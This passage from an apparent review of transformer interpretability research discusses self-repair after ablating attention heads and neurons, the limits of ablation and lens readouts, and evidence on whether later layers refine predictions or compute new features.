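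The share also depends on the quantity measured. If the example used a logit difference of 1 instead of a single logit of 15, the first term would be only 0.02, and the logit difference would fall by 0.49. This may help explain why the two 2026 studies of logit differences described below found a smaller role for normalization.

Individual feed-forward neurons account for another part of self-repair. Suppose a head contributes $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds with $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer often accounted for much of the repair, but the neurons varied by prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron had one of the ten largest repair effects on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

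### Dormant backups or existing opposition

Backup heads are best known from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the smallest GPT-2, three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

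Gong and colleagues searched for backups by measuring how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups. Of the methods they tested that used only the intact model, the best scored 0.665. Comparing each head's DLA before and after removing the three main heads scored 0.971, but this measure has an advantage because earlier researchers had identified the backups in much the same way.

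Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation doesn't switch on after damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much various later units each contributed.

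They describe the strength of the signal by a number $\lambda$. It is 1 at the neuron's normal activation and −1 at its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and it is 0 halfway between them. For most later units, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. For 52 of these it was negative, so the unit opposed the answer less, or supported it more, as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values between them fairly well, which makes a sudden switch unlikely for these units. These results don't show that most units oppose the main signal, because the researchers selected the 81 units for their connection to words about truth and falsity.

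A unit that fits this account can still look dormant. If $b=1$ and $\gamma=-1$, it contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 when $\lambda$ is 0. The unit seems to turn on when the main signal disappears, although its response to the signal never changed. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the sentences about names, and seven of them followed a line with a negative slope. The "dormant" heads that Gong and colleagues found may therefore have been responding in the same way all along.

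Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues examined. This figure isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between matching statements, which doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector. Most of their conclusions also come from testing only one task at one token position.

Some circuits seem to have no easily found backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the connections that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched for replacements. They found almost none, but they note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

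### Compensation in models of different sizes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They divided the resulting self-repair among the later heads that normally lower the predicted name's logit, all other components, and the final normalization. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model regained 0.97 of the lost logits. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 by lowering the name's logit less, and other components added 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

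They then compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, removing enough heads from each to eliminate a direct contribution of 0.5. The smallest model compensated completely, and its logit difference ended about 0.05 above the original. In the largest model, the logit difference fell by about 0.38. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing their suppression could recover less in the largest model.

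In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues held some later heads at their original outputs to prevent them from responding. The table shows how much of the logit difference four of the models lost. Negative numbers indicate a gain.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, all later parts respond | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
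| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, direct logit attribution (DLA) greatly overstates the effect of the removal unless one also prevents later layers from responding to it. The largest model still has backup heads, since holding them fixed raised its loss by 0.30, but all the responses together restored only about a third of the removed contribution.

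Size alone doesn't determine how well a model compensates. The Chinchilla model restored about 70% in its middle layers, although it is larger than most of the Pythia models. That experiment removed whole layers and tested factual recall, whereas Gupta and colleagues studied one type of sentence. DLA may therefore predict the effect of a removal better in some large models, but researchers have to check this for each task.

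### What ablation can get wrong

An ablated model can enter states that no text would produce and that it wasn't trained to handle. Setting an output to zero is especially risky because zero may be far from the component's usual range. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, 6 corresponds to $\lambda=1$, 4 to $\lambda=-1$, and 0 to $\lambda=-5$. Setting this neuron to zero therefore sends a much stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, instead of removing the neuron's information about truth.

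Replacing the activation with its average of 5 would remove the difference between these two statements. But if another pair had activations of 8 and 7, an average of 5 would again be outside the pair's normal range. Resample ablation takes the replacement from another text, so the output is realistic on its own but may not fit the rest of the new context. The results also vary with the text used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over several replacements.

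Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization scale while ablating. Freezing the scale removes one side effect and helps separate the response of later layers from that of the normalization, but the result is no longer the change that the complete model would show.

The size of a disturbance can also matter, apart from the information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by using disturbances of the same size, unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than on size. In a similar check on GPT-2, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did comparable damage, and their method no longer identified the known backups.

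Even a well-controlled ablation can hide a component's normal role. When Gao and Gao removed six of the heads that copy sentence classes to labels, it did no more damage than removing six random heads in the same layers. No single head of this type accounted for more than 5% of the effect, but the heads were essential as a group. A component with a small total effect may still do something when present, because the small effect shows only that the model can do without it under the tested conditions.

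Holding later components fixed has a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a direct contribution of 0.89 from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model while holding both groups of later heads at their original outputs. This caused a drop of 1.77. If holding the later heads only prevented compensation, we would expect a drop close to 0.89. The held outputs must also have affected other components, which were receiving an unusual combination of old and new vectors.

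### Using the measures together

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | What did each component add to the final score in this run? | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Ablating one component | How does the output change without it? | Its normal role, if other components compensate |
| DLA before and after ablation | Which later components changed their contribution? | Changes that affect the output only through still later layers |
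| Holding later components fixed | Does the effect depend on their response? | Side effects of combining outputs from different runs |
| Ablating several components together | Can they replace one another? | Backups outside the chosen group |

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a good first step for finding components that write an answer. Patching or ablation is a better first step for finding components that supply information to later ones, because these components may have no direct effect on the logits. When DLA disagrees with the total effect of removing a component, comparing later components' contributions with and without it can show which ones changed. Holding those later components fixed then tests whether they caused the disagreement.

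Gao and Gao combined these methods to study about two dozen heads that work against the label the model has seen most recently. Removing these heads nearly triples the model's average preference for the right label, but also leaves the model biased toward the most recent label. The heads lower the score on many prompts, and DLA alone might suggest that they harm the prediction, but they also correct an error that would otherwise depend on the order of the examples.

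## Iterative refinement and the layer at which predictions settle

When researchers remove an attention head, later layers often make up for part of its contribution. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, counts this self-repair as support for iterative refinement, the hypothesis that layers gradually improve one representation instead of building entirely new ones. The support is indirect, because compensating for a missing head isn't the same as improving a prediction when no head is removed. Lens readouts test the hypothesis more directly. They usually get closer to the final output in later layers, but on multiple-choice questions much of the change can happen at a single layer. The layer at which a prediction seems to settle also depends heavily on the method used to decode it.

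### Conditions that could fail

Every residual network adds vectors to a running total, so "gradual improvement" can describe almost anything such a network does. The hypothesis becomes testable if it requires three things:

- Convergence: on individual prompts, the readouts get closer to the final output from layer to layer.
- Small updates: each layer changes the residual stream only slightly.
- Similar work: neighbouring layers do much the same kind of computation.

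A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, thirty layers could each make a small update while carrying out a different step of a calculation. Readouts can test only convergence, because the other two conditions concern the updates themselves.

Some convergence is automatic, because the last readout is the final output. Suppose each layer added a random vector with mean zero and expected squared length $\sigma^2$, independent of all the others. The expected squared distance between the residual stream after layer $l$ and its final value would be

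$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_L-h_l\rVert^2=(L-l)\,\sigma^2,$$

which shrinks steadily although the layers refine nothing. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a related finding about real architectures: the top-ranked tokens settle in order even in untrained networks. A steady approach to the output is therefore weak evidence. Failures are more informative, such as readouts that move away from the output for several layers, or that stay equally far from it and then cover most of the distance in one step.

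### Origins in image recognition

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) sought to explain why deleting or reordering layers of trained image networks caused little loss of accuracy, which would be surprising if each layer built a new representation from the one before. They proposed that the layers in a consecutive group, which they called a stage, all estimate the same features, with the first layer giving a rough estimate and the later layers improving it.

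Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$ of a stage, and $A_i$ the value it converges toward. Greff and colleagues require the estimate to be right on average over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k-A_i]=0.$$

Subtracting this condition for one layer from the condition for the next gives $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k-a_i^{k-1}]=0$, so each layer's contribution must average zero. They checked this prediction on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, while the fourth underestimated its features. The spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer. However, the random additions described above would also have an average error of zero and a shrinking spread if the target is the stage's own final output.

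Transformer layers often violate the zero-average condition. Later layers of GPT-Neo change the scores of certain tokens in the same direction on most prompts, which is why the logit lens is so biased there. Image networks change the size of their vectors between stages, and Greff and colleagues expected the level of representation to change at those points. A standard transformer keeps its vectors the same size throughout, so its architecture doesn't show where one stage would end and another begin.

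Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, asked how a layer's contribution affects the loss. Let $F_l$ be the contribution of layer $l$, and let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the output layer is applied directly to $h$, as in the logit lens. If the contribution is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}+F_l)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1})+F_l\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}).$$

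The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a contribution of (−0.1, 0.1), the dot product is −0.3, so the loss falls by about 0.3. Applying the expansion to every layer gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_0)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}F_l\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{l-1}).$$

Training reduces the left-hand side, which it can do by making the dot products negative. Each layer then moves the representation in a direction that lowers the loss, much like a step of gradient descent.

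Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on four residual networks that classify small images. The average cosine between contribution and gradient was negative at every layer, and more negative in the upper layers. The lower layers could change the representation drastically, and the researchers concluded that these layers mostly learn new representations while the upper ones refine them. Within the last stage, accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues report a similar result for transformers, where the layers' updates opposed the loss gradient at least 95% of the time.

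A negative dot product with the gradient is limited evidence of refinement. Half of all possible directions have one, so a layer can pass this test without moving close to the direction of steepest descent. Training also favors a low sum across layers, which doesn't require every layer's term to be negative. Most importantly, a layer that computes something entirely new can also lower the loss, so the test doesn't distinguish refinement from its main alternative.

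A falling loss is also different from convergence, because readouts can approach the final output while moving away from the right answer. In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The accuracy of the tuned-lens readouts peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

### Match rates across layers

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2020) provided early evidence from a language model, the 16-layer Wikipedia model. The study decoded the residual stream at each layer and compared its top token with the model's final prediction. About a third of the predictions already matched in the bottom few layers, and the share grew quickly from layer 10 onward. The probability of the token the model finally predicted rose in a similar way. The study concluded that most "hard" decisions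 occur before the last layer.

Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens to models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that the models' predictions had a strong tendency to converge smoothly, with lower perplexity at each successive layer.

Such averages can hide sudden changes. Suppose each of ten prompts reaches its final prediction in a single jump, at a different layer. The match rate then rises by ten percentage points at each of those layers, although no prediction changed gradually. A match in an early layer may also be temporary, since a token can rank first at layer 3, drop at layer 6 and return to first at layer 12. Some early matches require little information about the context, because a readout that always ranked "the" first would match whenever the model ended up predicting "the".

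### Guesses that later layers replace

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined which tokens rank highest in early-layer predictions. They applied existing tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary by token frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text, and all tokens outside the top thousand make up 35–40%.

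In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in over 75% of first-layer readouts, compared with about a third of final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first in about 10% of early readouts, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer. About 80% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten were no longer ranked first at the end, and neither were almost 100% of those from outside the top thousand. The other models showed similar patterns.

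Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, early layers have little information about the context, so the model predicts common tokens there, and later layers replace them as more contextual information becomes available.

### Whether the guess belongs to the lens

A tuned lens could produce the same pattern even if the early layers proposed nothing. Its training minimizes the divergence from the final output. Suppose a layer contains no usable information about the next token, so the lens can only give the same distribution $q$ on every prompt. The part of the average divergence that depends on $q$ is

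$$-\sum_t \bar p_t\log q_t,$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average final probability of token $t$. This is smallest when $q=\bar p$. The best lens for an uninformative layer therefore returns the model's average prediction, with a very common token at the top. This fits the earlier finding that the lens's advantage in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes almost entirely from its constant.

Gupta and colleagues argue against this possibility. They point out that the lenses for all layers have the same training objective, yet frequent tokens dominate only the early readouts. But we would expect the same pattern from the lens itself, because it falls back on frequent tokens only where it can extract little information. They also show that the average probability the lens gives each token in early layers is close to the token's average probability in the final output, but an uninformative lens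 would match those averages as well.

As their most direct control, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the word "the" on the loss cut to a thousandth of its usual level. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early readouts. They conclude that the frequent tokens in these readouts reflect the content of the early layers.

This result is hard to interpret because it depends on how they reduced the influence of "the". If they multiplied the word's term in the divergence by 0.001, the ideal lens would give it a thousandth of its normal odds against other tokens, whatever the layer contained. Its continued high rank would then suggest that training hadn't fully adapted the lens to the new loss. If they instead skipped most positions where the model predicted "the", the word would still have had some probability at many other positions,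 so even an uninformative lens could rank it highly.

In early layers, by contrast, the logit lens mostly favours tokens outside the top thousand. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its inability to decode those layers. That is a good reason to distrust its early readouts, but it doesn't show that the tuned lens reveals a guess the model has made.

The early readouts still carry some information, since about 20% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten survive to the end. A lens that always returned "the" would probably do worse, because the word makes up only 4–5% of the text, although the model may rank it first more often than that. We think the study shows that an affine map can extract little information about the next token from the first layers. It doesn't show that the model first predicts "the" and then changes its prediction.

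### Replacement and refinement

Even if the guesses are real, replacing 80% of them doesn't fit the original idea of refinement very well. In the image-network account, the first layer of a stage gives a rough version of the final result. For the text "Today is a sunny", an early guess of "the" is what one would guess without having read the text, rather than a rough version of "day".

Convergence can still hold in such a case, because it concerns the whole distribution. Suppose the probability of "day" is 0.01, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in five successive readouts. The leading token changes, but the prediction approaches its final state gradually. If the probabilities are instead 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.8, the leading token also changes, but the prediction shifts almost all at once. Both cases count equally toward the 80%, so that figure shows how much the predictions change after the first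 layer, but not whether they change gradually.

### Options, facts and parts of speech

Gupta and colleagues also studied in which layers particular kinds of answers appear. In one test, they gave the models four worked examples, followed by a multiple-choice question or a sentence to label, for instance as "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers rose to the top of the tuned-lens ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing in later layers. On the knowledge test MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's predictions were biased toward option A in the middle of the network. On the sentiment task, they favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

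They checked this division with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They took the vector from the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU prompt. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this change came close to the layer where the permitted answers first filled the top ranks of the tuned lens. It didn't in Llama3-8B, because tokens outside the permitted answers, such as "neutral", stayed near the top and delayed the transition measured by the lens.

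The patching results are good evidence that the type of answer becomes fixed at the last position partway through the network. Before that point, later layers can still take the right type of answer from the MMLU prompt. But the measure counts any sentiment label as a sentiment answer, so it doesn't show whether the inserted vector already contained the specific choice. The claim that models first collect the options and then choose among them still rests mainly on the readouts.

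A second test used facts whose answers have one, two or three tokens, such as "New York City". The researchers recorded the layer at which each token first reached the top of the readout, counting only correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, single-token answers reached the top at about layer 15 of 32. For three-token answers, the first token did so at about layer 27, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12. It makes sense that later tokens appear at earlier layers, because "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York".

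The comparison isn't exact because the sets of prompts differ. Pythia's results for three-token answers come from 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third. When the model recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones, though later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than the first token.

In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that easier words need less computation. However, if early readouts rank "the" first on most prompts, it will reach first place early whenever it is the final prediction, even if the model hasn't yet used the context. Measuring when a token enters first place for the last time gave similar results. This measure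 avoids counting brief early appearances, but it doesn't correct for a token that ranks first by default and stays there.

### A large change at one layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that models commit to multiple-choice answers abruptly. They gave four instruction-tuned models 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the option letters against one another. They define the hard decision layer as the layer where the model's final choice rises most in rank, on average.

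The table shows the accuracy of the top-ranked option on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

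Some layer must always have the largest gain, so the evidence of a sudden change is the size of that gain. In Qwen, the average rank of the final choice improved from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01 at layer 25, which means that the option the model finally chose ranked first there on nearly every question. Although averaging can make sudden changes look gradual, it can't easily make changes spread over many layers look this sudden.

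A single decision layer describes the other models less well. Llama's accuracy rose another 14 to 17 percentage points after its decision layer on three of the four datasets. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the largest gain came at layer 23 instead of layer 18, and accuracy then fell from 41% to 32%. Llama's results in particular are better described as a large step followed by further changes than as a final decision at one layer.

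The step also stayed at the same layer when the number of options varied from three to five, and fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight comparisons. The form of the labels mattered more. With Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy on one dataset rose from 27% to 57% at layer 25 and then to 77% by the final layer. With letters, it was already 70% after layer 25 and reached 72% by the final layer. If the layer only selected the right content, we would expect the form of the labels to matter less.

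The model may identify the right option earlier, with its letter becoming readable through the unembedding only at this layer. The logit lens can't distinguish a decision at layer 25 from the translation of an earlier decision into an output letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also note that earlier layers might represent the same option as "b" or "second". The pattern was weaker in their limited tests on free-form answers to mathematics problems, where Qwen's top token still settled around layer 25 but the other candidates followed no clear pattern.

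Predictions on multiple-choice questions therefore converge unevenly, at least when measured with the logit lens. This is compatible with the smooth curves for ordinary text, because those curves average over many kinds of tokens whose predictions may settle at different layers.

### The settling layer depends on the reader

*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of readout matters. Its method decodes a vector by running it through the model's remaining layers with restricted attention. In the main version, the position being decoded still attends to the earlier text in every remaining layer, but the earlier positions no longer exchange information with one another. A typical attention output, estimated from other text, replaces that exchange.

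Gu and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, and OLMo3-7B, which has 32. On average, their readouts settled on the model's top token for the final 82% of layers in SmolLM3 and 81% in OLMo3, compared with at most 11% for the logit lens and the J-lens. In SmolLM3, that is about 30 layers for the new method and no more than about four for the lenses. They left out the tuned lens because its training uses the same output that they score the readouts against.

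The new readouts match the final output more closely partly because they include more of the remaining computation. With unrestricted attention, the method would reproduce the complete model, and every prediction would appear to settle before the first layer. The logit lens is at the other extreme and skips all the later layers. The layer at which a prediction appears to settle therefore depends on how much of the later computation the readout performs.

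An early settling layer in this method therefore means that the current vectors, together with the remaining layers and limited attention, are enough to produce the answer, not that the model has already found it. When Gu and colleagues blocked all further exchange between positions, the average divergence from the output was 0.87 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.93 in OLMo3. Letting the decoded position attend to the earlier text reduced it to 0.16 and 0.15. Much of what the lenses miss is thus information from the text that has not yet reached the position.

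No readout can therefore identify a single true layer at which a model makes its prediction. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable if they use the same model and readout, although a readout may decode some kinds of answers better than others.

### Harder inputs and later answers

If layers refine a prediction step by step, harder inputs might need more layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They measured difficulty separately, using 143 saved versions of Pythia-12B from different points in training to find when the model's answer to each question became fixed. On all 11 reported multiple-choice tasks, predictions for questions the model learned later tended to settle in later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

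The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of the tasks. On one test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the choice of lens reversed the conclusion. *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that the depth at which a model resolves a word helps predict how long people take to read it, a human measure of difficulty.

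Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty by generating family stories that require a chain of two to ten relations, with 100 stories for each length. In a short one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model should continue with "daughter". They applied the logit lens at the last token to models with up to 14 billion parameters.

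In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains, which is some evidence that larger models use more layers for harder problems. But accuracy was also lower on long chains, and a small increase is harder to detect in 100 stories, so part of the delay on long chains may come from the measurement.

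The same readouts clearly show that predictions don't always converge steadily. In almost all models, the combined probability of family words was very high about two thirds of the way through the network, but it dipped in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning answered up to half of the ten-relation stories correctly at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where its top token was often a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the prompts weren't in the model's chat format.

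They also used patching to find the layers at which information about a changed relation left its original position and reached the last token. In longer stories, the information began spreading to later tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but only in stories that originally contained nothing but brothers and sisters. So a harder problem can change the layers at which a model gathers information without changing the layer at which the answer becomes readable.

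Training can strengthen the link between difficulty and depth. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. When they changed only the attention weights, through small added matrices, the models solved long and short chains at similar depths. When they changed all the weights, answers to longer chains became readable at later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. The attention-only models kept their language ability and handled the longer chains without losing accuracy.

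## Whether later layers refine the prediction or compute something new

Besides convergence, iterative refinement requires small updates and similar work in neighbouring layers. Researchers have to test for both by examining what each layer contributes. In most models measured so far, the middle layers make small updates, while the first and last layers make large ones. It is harder to establish whether neighbouring layers do similar work. When researchers skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the network seemed mostly to adjust the prediction for the current token. But circuit studies of other models have found layers that use an intermediate fact to compute a new one.

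### The size and direction of a contribution

Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's contribution with the residual stream it is added to. They measured its relative size $\rho_l$ and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\rho_l=\frac{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert},\qquad \cos_l=\frac{(a_l+m_l)\cdot h_{l-1}}{\lVert a_l+m_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert}.$$

Suppose the residual stream is (4, 0). Any contribution of length 1 then has a relative size of 0.25, whatever its direction. A contribution of (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the stream and strengthens what is already there, (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 and erases a quarter of it, and (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and adds something new.

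This reading is less reliable in a real model, which probably represents more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, which is called superposition. If a layer writes a new feature at 60° to the residual stream, its contribution has a cosine of 0.5, even though it strengthened no existing feature. A layer can also strengthen an existing direction and write a new one at the same time. The contribution (1, 1) does both, but its cosine of 0.71 would be read as strengthening alone. Csordás and colleagues point out both problems.

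The relative size needs a baseline because it tends to shrink with depth even before training, when all sublayers have outputs of about the same length but the residual stream grows. If the embedding and every layer's contribution have length 1 and are all perpendicular, $h_{l-1}$ has length $\sqrt l$. The relative size is then $1/\sqrt l$, or 0.5 at layer 4, 0.25 at layer 16 and 0.125 at layer 64. Training could make up for this with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay discourages large weights.

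Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The size of each sublayer's output relative to the residual stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The growth of the residual stream alone would produce a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sudden drop.

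The cosine changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, positive in the next few, and then mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it turned positive again. Taken at face value, these signs mean that layers in the later part of the first half mostly erase what is already there, while layers in the second half mostly strengthen it.

The other Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern in the cosine, but not always in the size. In Qwen 3 14B, later contributions shrank much less. In Qwen 3 32B, which differed most, early layers seemed less important than late ones.

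### Skipping one layer

A contribution's size doesn't show whether later layers use it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. With $\Delta h_l=h_l-h_{l-1}$ for the normal contribution and $\Delta\bar h_l$ for the contribution after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta h_l-\Delta\bar h_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h_l\rVert}.$$

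A value of 0 means the later layer did exactly what it had done before. The researchers recorded the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only rarely.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the output probabilities. The late layers therefore matter for predicting the current token, even though they depend little on one another.

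In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only at tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects on the tokens after that position. Skipping layers in the second half of the model barely affected these later tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

The architecture explains some of this. A layer's contribution can reach future tokens only through attention in higher layers, so the last layer can't affect them, and in an 80-layer model only ten layers can pass on what layer 70 adds. But this would cause a gradual decline, whereas the observed change is sharp and occurs about halfway up. Logit-lens readouts also began to approach the final output at about that depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the current token's probabilities instead of computing results for later use.

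Because this finding relies on maximum changes, the evidence for one half of it is stronger than for the other. If even the largest change in later layers is small, the late layers' influence on each other must be weak on all the tokens tested. But a large maximum change in the output could come from a single token across the ten problems, so it doesn't show that a typical prediction needs every late layer. The measure also compares whole vectors, so it could miss a small change in a direction that decides the answer.

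To find layers that use each other's output directly, the researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. In a few pairs, the later layer depended noticeably on the earlier one, and some of these layers were far apart. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers seemed to work independently of what other layers had computed at previous tokens. The model began to combine this information only at about layer 40, much of it in a single layer. So at least one model seems to do important new work in its second half.

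### Comparing shallow and deep models

If deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of their vectors should be hard to predict from a shallower model's vectors. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map from the small model's residual stream to the large model's and measured the prediction error relative to the length of the target vector.

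Layers at the same relative depth matched best; for example, the middle layers of the small model best predicted the middle layers of the large one. Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the large model spreads the same computation over more layers.

The comparison covers only one pair of models. Their layers could match in order even if the larger model did additional computation, because both models start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions. The additional computation would be in the part of the larger model's vectors that the maps fail to predict. The size of the errors is therefore better evidence about new computation than the location of the smallest errors.

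More layers seem to help. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after controlling for the widths of the residual stream and feed-forward layers. The linear maps don't show how the extra layers produce this improvement.

### Three explanations of why depth helps

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations of how extra layers help a model. In composition, layers build more abstract features from simpler ones, so a deeper model can represent things that a shallower one can't. In smooth dynamics, the layers follow a continuous path in small steps, and a deeper model follows it more accurately. In ensemble averaging, many layers make noisy estimates of the same overall change, and their errors partly cancel when the model adds the estimates.

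| | Composition | Smooth dynamics | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates in a deeper model | Similar early layers, with new steps added later | Smaller at each layer | Smaller at each layer |
| Neighbouring updates | No general prediction | Similar directions | Weakly correlated |
| Loss caused by limited depth $\ell$ | Depends on the data | Proportional to $1/\ell^3$ after full training | Proportional to $1/\ell$ |

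Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream vector on two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90°, while most middle layers turned it by roughly 26°. On 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made fairly even updates. On the other 0.4%, the vector stopped changing early. The researchers checked some of these tokens and found that they were the first in their documents.

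Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle by which each middle layer turned the vector was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so a model with twice as many layers turned it about half as far at each one. This doesn't fit the idea that the middle layers are used mainly for composition. Neighbouring updates were also only weakly correlated, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although OPT's last few layers behaved differently.

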